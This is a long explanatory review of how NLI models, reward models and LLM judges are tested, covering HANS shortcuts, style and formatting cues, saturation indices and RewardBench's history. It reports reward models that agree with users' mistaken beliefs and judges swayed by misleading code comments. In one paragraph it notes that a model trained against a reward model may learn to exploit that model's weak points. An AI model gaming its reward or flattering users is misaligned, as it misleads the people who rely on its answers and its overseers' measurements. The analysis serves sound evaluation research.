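BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it labeled almost every pair an entailment, so it averaged 97% on the pairs that were entailments and 12% on those that were not. Its overall accuracy was about 55%, compared with 50% for a program that always answers "entailment". The other three models in the study averaged 8% or less on the non-entailment pairs, where shortcuts give the wrong answer.

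Training on MultiNLI did little to teach models anything better than the lexical overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it is right in 89% of these cases. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that the workers who wrote the hypotheses may have reused the premise's words to save effort when they needed a true sentence.

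The HANS pairs came from 30 templates, each of which produced 1,000 pairs. A shortcut gives the right answer on pairs from half of the templates. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each grammatical pattern the test requires.

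HANS is harder for people too. Online workers scored 76% on it, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not relying on word overlap. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain BERT's errors, which almost all came from labeling non-entailed pairs as entailed.

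### Retraining and larger models

Earlier research had found that BERT could handle grammatical tasks that require telling a subject from an object. Yet it scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data were mainly responsible for this failure. To test this, they added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

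Some of that improvement came from learning the templates. In one experiment, the researchers left out training examples in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis but kept those in which it does not. BERT scored 0% on the missing kind, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment. The researchers also tested an outside dataset of comparison sentences whose labels depend on word order. Retraining raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, like those in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long.

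Chance also affected the result. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared copies of BERT that did about equally well on MultiNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on examples where lexical overlap is misleading, and from 0% to 66% on examples where the subject and object are exchanged. Someone choosing among these copies by MultiNLI score could therefore have picked one that ignored word order.

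Later models did better. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports that increasing model size and training length both made models less dependent on word overlap, in a study of entailment, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models trained on MultiNLI were 56.2% accurate on non-entailed HANS pairs. That is a large improvement on BERT's 12%, but still not much better than guessing.

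The same models scored 93.6% on non-entailed MultiNLI pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, so high overlap alone seldom misled them there. HANS also requires a model to handle passives and words like "probably", which rarely matter in MultiNLI. A low HANS score can therefore reflect both a reliance on overlap and a lack of training on such language.

### RewardBench items with the same right answer

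*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a broad invariance test for judges. It alters RewardBench items in 28 ways, most of which apply equally to the chosen and the rejected response. For example, putting ten quotation marks on each side of both answers makes both uglier, so the ranking should stay the same. A few alterations are challenge tests, because they attach a misleading cue to each response.

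The study covered eleven judges: seven reward models, three openly available LLM judges and GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues chose all except GPT-4o from the top of the RewardBench ranking on 2 December 2024. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judges lost under seven of the alterations. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Alteration | Median loss | Range | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
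| Quotation marks around everything | 0 | −4 to 2 | 1 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 4 | −6 to 17 | 3 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 11 | 7 to 16 | 7 |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones from other alphabets | 32 | 9 to 39 | 9 |
| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics) | 13 | −1 to 23 | 19 |
| The comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 2 | −22 to 20 | 2 |
| "Bad" on the correct program, "good" on the faulty one | 57 | 30 to 86 | 30 |

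One of the two tests with code comments checks whether a judge ignores irrelevant text, and the other checks whether it resists a misleading cue. Most judges coped when both programs carried the same comment. When the comments contradicted the code, eight of the eleven fell below 50%, so they followed the comments more often than the programs. One reward model's accuracy rose by 22 points when both programs were called bad, which is also a concern because a comment that appears in both should not help.

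Wu and colleagues tested whether judges used the layout cue in RewardBench's mathematics items by giving each solution the other's format. The accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 22.6% of the items. GPT-4o fell from 79% to 59%, while the reward model InternLM2 20B improved by about a point. A judge that used only the format would have fallen from nearly 100% to nearly zero, so the cue helped some judges considerably but was not their only basis for a verdict.

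The alterations changed the ranking of judges as well as their scores. The reward model that scored highest on the original items was no longer the best of the seven under 18 of the 28 alterations.

### Correct answers in a plain style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests two cues, length and formatting, more systematically. It contains about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, usually both from GPT-4o, so a judge cannot rely on recognizing the style of the stronger model. GPT-4o then rewrote both responses so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists.

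A correct answer and an incorrect one can differ by a single term. One answer about Schrödinger's cat correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and another is identical except that it says "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, which added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

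Three styles for the correct response and three for the incorrect one make nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them the styles match, in three the correct response has the richer style (*easy* comparisons), and in three the incorrect one does (*hard* comparisons). For one reward model, FsfairX, the results on general-knowledge questions were:

| Correct response | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
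|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed and formatted | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

This reward model averaged 93% on the easy comparisons and 19% on the hard ones. It often recognised the correct answer when the styles matched, but it almost never chose a short correct answer over a detailed wrong one.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score among nearly 40 reward models. Across all subjects, it scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on matched ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Liu and colleagues stress that 46.6% is worse than guessing. The 42-point gap between easy and hard comparisons is better evidence of the problem, because a judge that resists the cue on some subjects and follows it on others can also score near 50%. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward depended less on style, scoring 81.0% on easy comparisons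 and 56.1% on hard ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When people share the preference

Favouring a style is not always a mistake, since readers may like lists too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared judges' preferences with people's on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard.

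The judges were four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges chose lists over ordinary prose in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these, because people usually chose the lists too. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The three LLM judges favoured flattering answers in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

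Averaged over the five features, models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that must come from close votes, where the majority of three people may not match what most readers would choose. But close votes cannot explain why the features correlated positively with a reward model's preferences (+0.36) and negatively with people's (−0.12).

The researchers then looked for the source of the habit in 2,500 of the reward models' training examples. When only one response used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is slight, yet reward models favoured jargon much more than people did. As with overlap in MultiNLI, the cue was right more often than not in the training data, though the pattern in MultiNLI was much stronger. The link to training data here also rests on correlations,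 because no experiment retrained the models with only the imbalance removed.

### Newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now try to remove it from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether such efforts had worked. Three are second-generation Skywork models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

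For the length test, the researchers took school mathematics questions and compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, one of similar length and one nearly three times as long. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it often picked the correct answer when that answer was long. Several of the newer models sometimes preferred an incorrect short answer to a correct long one. Their developers had evidently reduced the bias toward long answers so far that they created a bias toward short ones. A benchmark that checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this new bias.

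All five models also penalized hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. These errors meant choosing a wrong answer over a correct one, which is harder to justify than preferring the more confident of two correct answers. The models also favored the confident answer when both were wrong.

To test for *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user regardless of the facts, the researchers used only questions that the reward model already answered correctly, then added the user's opinion to each one.

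| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The second row shows the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. It agreed with a mistaken user in almost a third of cases on questions it could otherwise answer. The Allen Institute's model was nearly perfect when the user was right, but much of that agreement must have been deference, since it also agreed with most of the wrong suggestions.

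Order can matter as well. The LLM judges in MT-Bench tended to favour whichever response came first. A reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot have this bias, but Fein and colleagues found a related one when the question listed several possible answers. Moving the correct answer to a different place in the list changed the results of all five models, with deviations of 2% to 28% depending on the model and position.

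### Stress tests for LLM judges

The Judge Reliability Harness is a program that generates such tests for any LLM judge. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick graded altered responses from four existing benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks concern harmful requests and require a yes or no. The fourth, Persuade, consists of school essays graded from 1 to 6.

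No judge was reliable on every benchmark. Dev and colleagues concluded that changes in formatting, such as extra blank lines or indentation, reduced the judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing did. Their control test, which gave the judges unchanged copies of the original texts, makes that doubtful. Its scores measure how often the judges give the expected grade when nothing has been altered.

| Average over four judges | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
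|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three formatting changes | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

On Persuade, the judges matched the expected grade less often on unchanged essays than on paraphrased ones, so the low scores for formatting reflect the difficulty of matching a grade on a six-point scale more than the effect of formatting. The HarmBench results fit the researchers' conclusion, but on FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than any other change shown. Each test used only about ten texts, so one changed verdict could move a judge's score by about ten points.

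The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents at work. A language model edited 16 of these records to add violations of the grading rules, and people corrected most of the edits. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test and was the newest judge in the study, gave the right verdict on 11 of the 16 records. The other three judges were each right on 14. This difference is too small to rank the judges, but the results don't suggest that the newest model was the safest choice.

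### The drops on one scale

These results can be compared only if the tests have the same chance level. Each test below is a choice between two verdicts, so guessing would score 50%. The judge in every row except the first is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. RM-Bench used the original version, and reWordBench used an updated one.

| Test | Original items, or cue helps | Altered items, or cue misleads | Drop in points |
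|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: word overlap (BERT) | 97% | 12% | 85 |
| reWordBench: misleading comments in code | 92.7% | 22.0% | 70.7 |
| RM-Bench: length and formatting | 89.0% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| reWordBench: exchanged answer formats | 95.3% | 72.7% | 22.6 |
| reWordBench: paraphrase | 90.5% | 75.0% | 15.5 |

The starting points still differ, because the first figure in HANS and RM-Bench comes from items where the cue helps, while the original code had no misleading or helpful comments. The RM-Bench drop is 28 points when measured from pairs with matching styles. Even allowing for this difference, the judge followed length and formatting less consistently than BERT followed word overlap. Reliance on comments in code was closer to BERT's reliance on word overlap.

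The systems in this table are old, and so are many of the LLM judges in the other studies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which Ansari and colleagues included in their work on self-preference. The figures are good evidence that high benchmark scores have coexisted with fragile judgment, but we can't infer much from them about how fragile the best judges were at the end of 2026.

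### The objection that the inputs are unnatural

Few people surround a question with ten quotation marks or replace its letters with Cyrillic ones. If a judge fails only on such inputs, its score on standard tests may still be a fair guide to its performance in normal use. The contrast between 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on similar MultiNLI pairs supports this objection. So does reWordBench, where contrived inputs caused the largest losses and typing errors lowered scores by a median of only 4 points.

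Some of the more natural alterations also damaged the text. One method in reWordBench, which converts a passage to speech and back, turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Paraphrasing can also remove a real difference in quality, because a language model that rewrites both responses may repair clumsy writing in the worse one. That could explain part of the 11-point median loss, since many RewardBench pairs compare a strong model's response with a weak model's. Paraphrasing had little effect in *Personalized RewardBench*, where a single model wrote both responses, but the reward models there also started with lower accuracy and so had less to lose.

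The objection is much weaker against RM-Bench and the sycophancy test. Judges often have to compare a short correct answer with a long, neatly formatted wrong one, and users often mention a mistaken belief when they ask a question. Rare inputs can also matter if someone benefits from a high score. Judges have sometimes given high scores to answers with no content, and a language model trained against a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's weak points without anyone intending it.

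### Training judges to ignore the cue

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the fragility by training a reward model on paraphrases. For each response, they added a second term to the training penalty:

penalty = (score − target)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating, and the second penalizes the model for scoring a paraphrase differently. If the human rating is 4 and the model gives 4 to the response but 3 to its paraphrase, the usual penalty is zero. With α = 10, the value used in most of the experiments, the new penalty is 10.

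| RewardBench section | Original items, standard and new training | Altered items, standard and new training | Drop, standard and new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 90.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 15.3, 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6%, 66.4% | 54.1%, 57.7% | 16.6, 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 78.9% | 75.3%, 73.1% | 9.2, 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6%, 84.9% | 65.9%, 69.1% | 20.7, 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy became smaller in every section, and most of the alterations were unlike the paraphrases used in training. This is better evidence of general learning than BERT's perfect score on templates it had already seen. But part of the improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original items. In Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original items and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. In Safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered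 items.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method closer to the HANS retraining, giving reward models extra training examples in which the exaggerated version was the rejected response. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, so the extra examples corrected only a small part of the problem. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

Fein and colleagues left the training alone and edited the model's internal representation of each response, which is a long list of numbers. To find the direction associated with length, they averaged the representations of long correct answers and of short correct answers and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed the part of every new representation that lay along this direction, before the model computed its score:

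h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the original representation, p is the unit vector in the length direction, and p · h is the component of h along it. The edit reduced length bias whether a model had favoured long answers or short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of answer position in three. They did not work for sycophancy, because making a model agree less with mistaken users also made it agree less with users who were right.

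Letting a judge reason before it decides might also help, but the evidence is as mixed as it was for self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering by default, and its scores in the Judge Reliability Harness still ranged from 40% to 85% across the HarmBench tests. That range includes the judge's ordinary errors and noise from very small samples. Measuring the effect of reasoning would require running the same judge with and without it on the same altered pairs.

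## Saturation: when scores stop separating systems

Even a benchmark with correct labels and no usable cues stops being useful for ranking when the best systems all get nearly the same score. Researchers usually call this saturation, but the word covers several different situations. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows.

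If the top systems are indistinguishable but well below that limit, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and scores may spread out again when a better kind of system arrives. In slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests LLM judges on 3,808 tasks in which AI agents use software tools, may also have stagnated. Judges of every size scored between 77% and 82% on the hard queries without a reference answer. Structured grading criteria improved results by up to 6.5 points, so 82% is probably not the limit.

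*Human parity* means that a system scores as high as people who took the same test. Parity does not imply saturation, because systems can keep improving past it and remain easy to tell apart. *Mastery* means that systems have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Near-perfect scores on a sound benchmark would be evidence of mastery, and Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation is a sign of progress in that case. But artifacts like those in SNLI can produce the same scores without mastery.

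### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the five best systems cluster. If s₁ is the highest score and s₅ the fifth highest, both written as fractions, then

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, an estimate of how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the benchmark had different items of the same kind. R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 if the first and fifth systems have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

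The effective number of items, m, would ordinarily be n, the number of items in the test. The researchers use the square root of n instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items. With the full count, the largest benchmarks would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top system scored 99.2% and the fifth-ranked system 98.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92.

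The table has the five benchmarks that the researchers present as examples. Its last column recalculates the gap with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap in points | Index | Gap in standard errors, m = √n | Gap in standard errors, m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
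| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. When the standard error is calculated from the square root of the item count, none of the five benchmarks has a significant gap, even though the leader on Humanity's Last Exam was more than 11 points ahead of the fifth system. With the full item count, three of them do, including LiveCodeBench, which the index places in the high-saturation group. Leaderboard scores also vary with the prompt and the scoring procedure, which is some reason to use a larger standard error than the item count implies, but the square root does not estimate that variation.

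LiveBench has the highest index of the five, although its best systems scored only about 79%. The researchers treat the highest score so far as the benchmark's limit, so the leader is always at the limit. In practice, the index measures only whether the top scores are close together, so it can't be used to tell saturation from stagnation.

### Twenty-nine of sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, ANLI and the first RewardBench. They found most of their candidates in 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-nine benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

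The count of 29 depends on the choice of m. When the researchers set m to the full number of items instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation group (of five). The order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a statistical model that included all the benchmark properties. Age alone was a weak predictor. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers keep optimising their systems for the same fixed test, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause from their data.

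Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, partly because of the formula. If the first- and fifth-ranked systems score 90% and 87%, the index is 0.91 on a benchmark with 500 items and 0.73 on one with 5,000. More items make it easier to detect a real difference, but the study does not show that systems take longer to reach top scores on larger benchmarks.

The researchers also found no sign that keeping test items private prevents saturation. They compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so they could have missed even a large benefit. Another version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts eight private benchmarks and reaches the same conclusion. Keeping items private can prevent contamination, but developers can still learn what kind of question the test contains.

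Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as contamination or wrong labels, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, so researchers have had more time to find their faults.

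### How systems passed the human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE and SuperGLUE, the two collections that made entailment part of a general language score, had human baselines from the start or soon after. GLUE appeared in April 2018 with nine tasks, four of which were forms of entailment. Its human baseline, measured later, was 87.1. By early July 2019, XLNet, a successor to BERT, had reached 88.4.

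SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019 with harder tasks. People scored 89.8, and the best initial baseline, based on BERT, scored 71.5. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score in October 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it in January 2021 with 90.3. Systems took about 15 months to pass the human score on GLUE and 20 months on SuperGLUE, even though they started SuperGLUE more than 18 points behind.

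Scores on GLUE kept rising after systems passed the human score, and the best exceeded 90 before the end of 2019. The human figures came largely from online workers who had seen brief instructions and a few examples, so they were not an upper limit for careful experts. They were also averages over several tasks, so a system could pass the human average and still do worse than people on some tasks.

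A high score also did not show that a system had mastered entailment. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, but mislabelled nearly all of the non-entailed HANS pairs. Researchers thus had evidence that systems lacked part of the intended ability at about the same time as systems passed the human baseline.

Human parity is an even worse sign of saturation for judge benchmarks. GPT-4 already matched the human agreement rate in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, so by that standard the benchmark would have been saturated when it was published.

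### Entailment tests that developers stopped reporting

Developers of influential models such as BERT and T5 used entailment scores as evidence of progress. After large language models replaced these models, developers rarely reported entailment scores. According to Madaan and colleagues, the GPT-3 paper was the only one on a major large language model to include an entailment benchmark, and it covered only part of ANLI. GPT-3 did badly, and its developers concluded that the task was hard for general-purpose models.

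To find out whether the tests were still useful, Madaan and colleagues ran six models on five of them: SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third and hardest round of ANLI, and αNLI. Three of the models were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the other three came from Mistral. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not post-trained. The researchers gave each model a question with lettered options and counted the letter it rated most probable as its answer.

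Without a worked example in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example improved their accuracy sharply, and going beyond about ten made little further difference. A developer who tested a base model without examples could have concluded that it was bad at entailment when it mainly lacked an example of the format.

Given examples, the larger models were clearly better than the smaller ones on almost all the tests. The exception was αNLI, where Llama's accuracy levelled off at about 85% from the 70-billion-parameter version onwards. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some tests, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI. This shows that developers had stopped reporting ANLI while it could still separate their models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show how hard ANLI is for the best systems of late 2026.

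Contamination did not seem to explain the high scores. The researchers measured how much of each test item appeared in the training data as sequences of eight tokens, then compared accuracy on the whole test and on items with little overlap. They found practically no difference. Many items shared text with the training data, probably because their premises came from public sources, but that would not reveal the labels. ANLI showed a jump at the strictest setting, but the researchers considered it unreliable because so few clean items remained.

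A benchmark can also help developers follow a model during training, if scores rise steadily as the model improves. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and recorded their scores along the way. They measured steadiness with a rank correlation, which is 1 if every later score is higher than the one before. The correlation for MultiNLI accuracy was 0.77 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.34 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The tests were useful for following the larger model. The smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS during this training, so most of its variation was noise and the tests were nearly useless for following it.

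The researchers then read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model was marked wrong on. All of them involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. In one item, the premise was that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis was that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral. The right answer depends on the speaker's attitude to Cuba, which the premise leaves unclear. In ChaosNLI, 69 of 100 people chose contradiction for this item and 31 chose neutral.

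If all the remaining errors are like this, we can learn little more about the best models from MultiNLI, even though they score well below 100%. But 40 errors are a small sample, and the printed examples come from ChaosNLI, which includes only MultiNLI items on which the original annotators disagreed. If the other errors also came from ChaosNLI, we should expect them to be ambiguous. Even on an ambiguous item, one answer can be better than another. On the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI, the largest Llama model matched the original labels 64.0% of the time and the majority of the 100 new votes 69.7% of the time. Wrong original labels had made the model look less capable than it was, but it still disagreed with the majority on almost a third of the items.

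The five tests were therefore saturated to different degrees when developers stopped using them. αNLI was close to saturated for these models, and scores on MultiNLI were approaching the limit set by its labels. Models still had plenty of room to improve on ANLI, so its disappearance from developers' reports is not evidence that they had solved it. Judge benchmarks could also fall out of use before models solve them.

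### When RewardBench ran out of room

The Allen Institute for AI released the first RewardBench in March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. The announcement of *RewardBench* named five leading models, three of which were DPO models rather than separate reward models. None of the five appears in the ranking in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), where the top five scores are 93.6%, 93.1%, 92.7%, 92.2% and 91.8%. That paper took its comparison scores from a 2024 paper.

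With RewardBench's 2,985 items, these scores give a saturation index of 0.88. The paper's own reward model ranks first, half a point ahead of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. That lead is less than one standard error even with the full item count, so it is weak evidence that the new model is a better judge.

The cluster of scores near 93% was a temporary plateau. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, lists a score of 97.8% for a newer version of the Skywork model, from a generation its developers published in July 2025. The error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 2%.

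RewardBench therefore has no exact saturation date. By late 2024, the leading scores were too close for small differences to mean much, and by July 2025 the best score was almost at the maximum. This puts saturation roughly 9 to 16 months after release, similar to the time systems took to pass the human score on GLUE. But passing a human score is a different milestone from saturation, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

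One judge's results show that a high RewardBench score can be a poor measure of mastery. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several 7-billion-parameter judges, including RISE-Judge, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained for judging. This table compares RISE-Judge's accuracy on mathematics items with that of the standard Qwen model, which had no such training.

| Mathematics items from | Standard Qwen 2.5 7B | RISE-Judge |
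|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.6% | 99.3% |
| RM-Bench | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 39.9% | 54.6% |
| JudgeBench | 55.6% | 70.0% |

RISE-Judge scored nearly perfectly on RewardBench and about 15 points higher than Qwen on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, but no higher on RM-Bench. Its training evidently improved its judgment of mathematics somewhat. The much larger gain on RewardBench may come from correct and incorrect solutions being laid out differently, though confirming this would require testing RISE-Judge with the layouts swapped.

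### The index applied to RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 had more room at the top. In the paper's ranking, which includes some models that appeared after the benchmark's release, a second-generation Skywork model is first with 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth with 79.5%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and the gap is 4.6 points. The saturation index depends almost entirely on the effective number of items:

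| Effective number of items | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (item count ignored) | 54.5 points | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 43.2 (square root of 1,865) | 8.3 points | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 1,865 | 1.3 points | 3.65 | 0.000002 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested all three settings and chose the middle one as their default. Under that setting, RewardBench 2 was already highly saturated when its best reward model still got about a sixth of the test wrong. With the full count and the same scores, it belongs in the group with the lowest saturation.

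The index is only approximate here because its formula assumes that every item counts equally. Malik and colleagues average the scores from six domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties carry as much weight as the 495 in Focus. Ties also has its own scoring rule. If we treat Ties as ordinary accuracy and calculate the error separately for each domain, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The gap between the first and fifth systems is then 3.0 standard errors and the index is about 0.0001, so the two systems are still clearly distinguishable.

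The index of 0.73 reflects the noise allowance built into the default setting. With 1,865 items and scores in this range, the leader would need to be about 5 points ahead of the fifth system to avoid the high-saturation label. That margin may be sensible for someone who doubts that leaderboard scores are comparable, but a smaller lead doesn't mean the judges are equally good.

The index uses only the first and fifth scores, so it also doesn't measure the gaps between neighbouring ranks. The second-placed system on RewardBench 2 scored 82.1%, only about 1.3 standard errors behind the leader. A developer could reasonably conclude that the first system was better than the fifth, but not that it was better than the second.

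The average also hides large differences between domains. Among the 21 systems in the paper's main ranking, the five best scores range from 96.6% to 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether a judge can spot off-topic or otherwise unresponsive answers, and from 54.4% to 66.3% on precise instructions. Focus scores were close to the maximum, while the precise-instruction items could still separate the leaders. Reporting the domains separately would keep the harder ones useful after the easier ones have stopped distinguishing between judges.

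### The standings in 2026

Wizwand lists a best score of 92.1% on RewardBench 2, eight points above the leader in the paper's ranking. Scores on RM-Bench have risen even more, from a best average of about 70% in the original paper to 96% on Wizwand now. RM-Bench tests whether length and formatting mislead reward models, so this gain suggests that the best recent models depend far less on style than those of 2024.

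Wizwand is an uncertain guide to the best current judges because its lists are incomplete and its figures come from different research groups, which may not have tested their judges in the same way. The site gives 57.5% as the best score on RewardBench 2's precise instructions subset, although the benchmark's own paper had already reported 66.3%, so the true records may be higher than the ones it shows.

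Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench* page, with results from January 2026, compares eight general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V3 is first with 84.2%, and the fifth model scored 79.8%. The site's broader page lists 93.3% for a judge called OpenRS, which suggests that JudgeBench has much less room for improvement than the comparison of general-purpose models implies.

A Stanford database marks JudgeBench as not saturated, but its entry covers only 19 systems. The entry also lists just 350 items, which limits how finely the benchmark can rank judges. Two judges that scored 84.1% and 79.5% on JudgeBench would be only 1.6 standard errors apart, although the same scores are easy to separate on RewardBench 2. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a small model called Kev-4B scored 65% on JudgeBench, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 68%.

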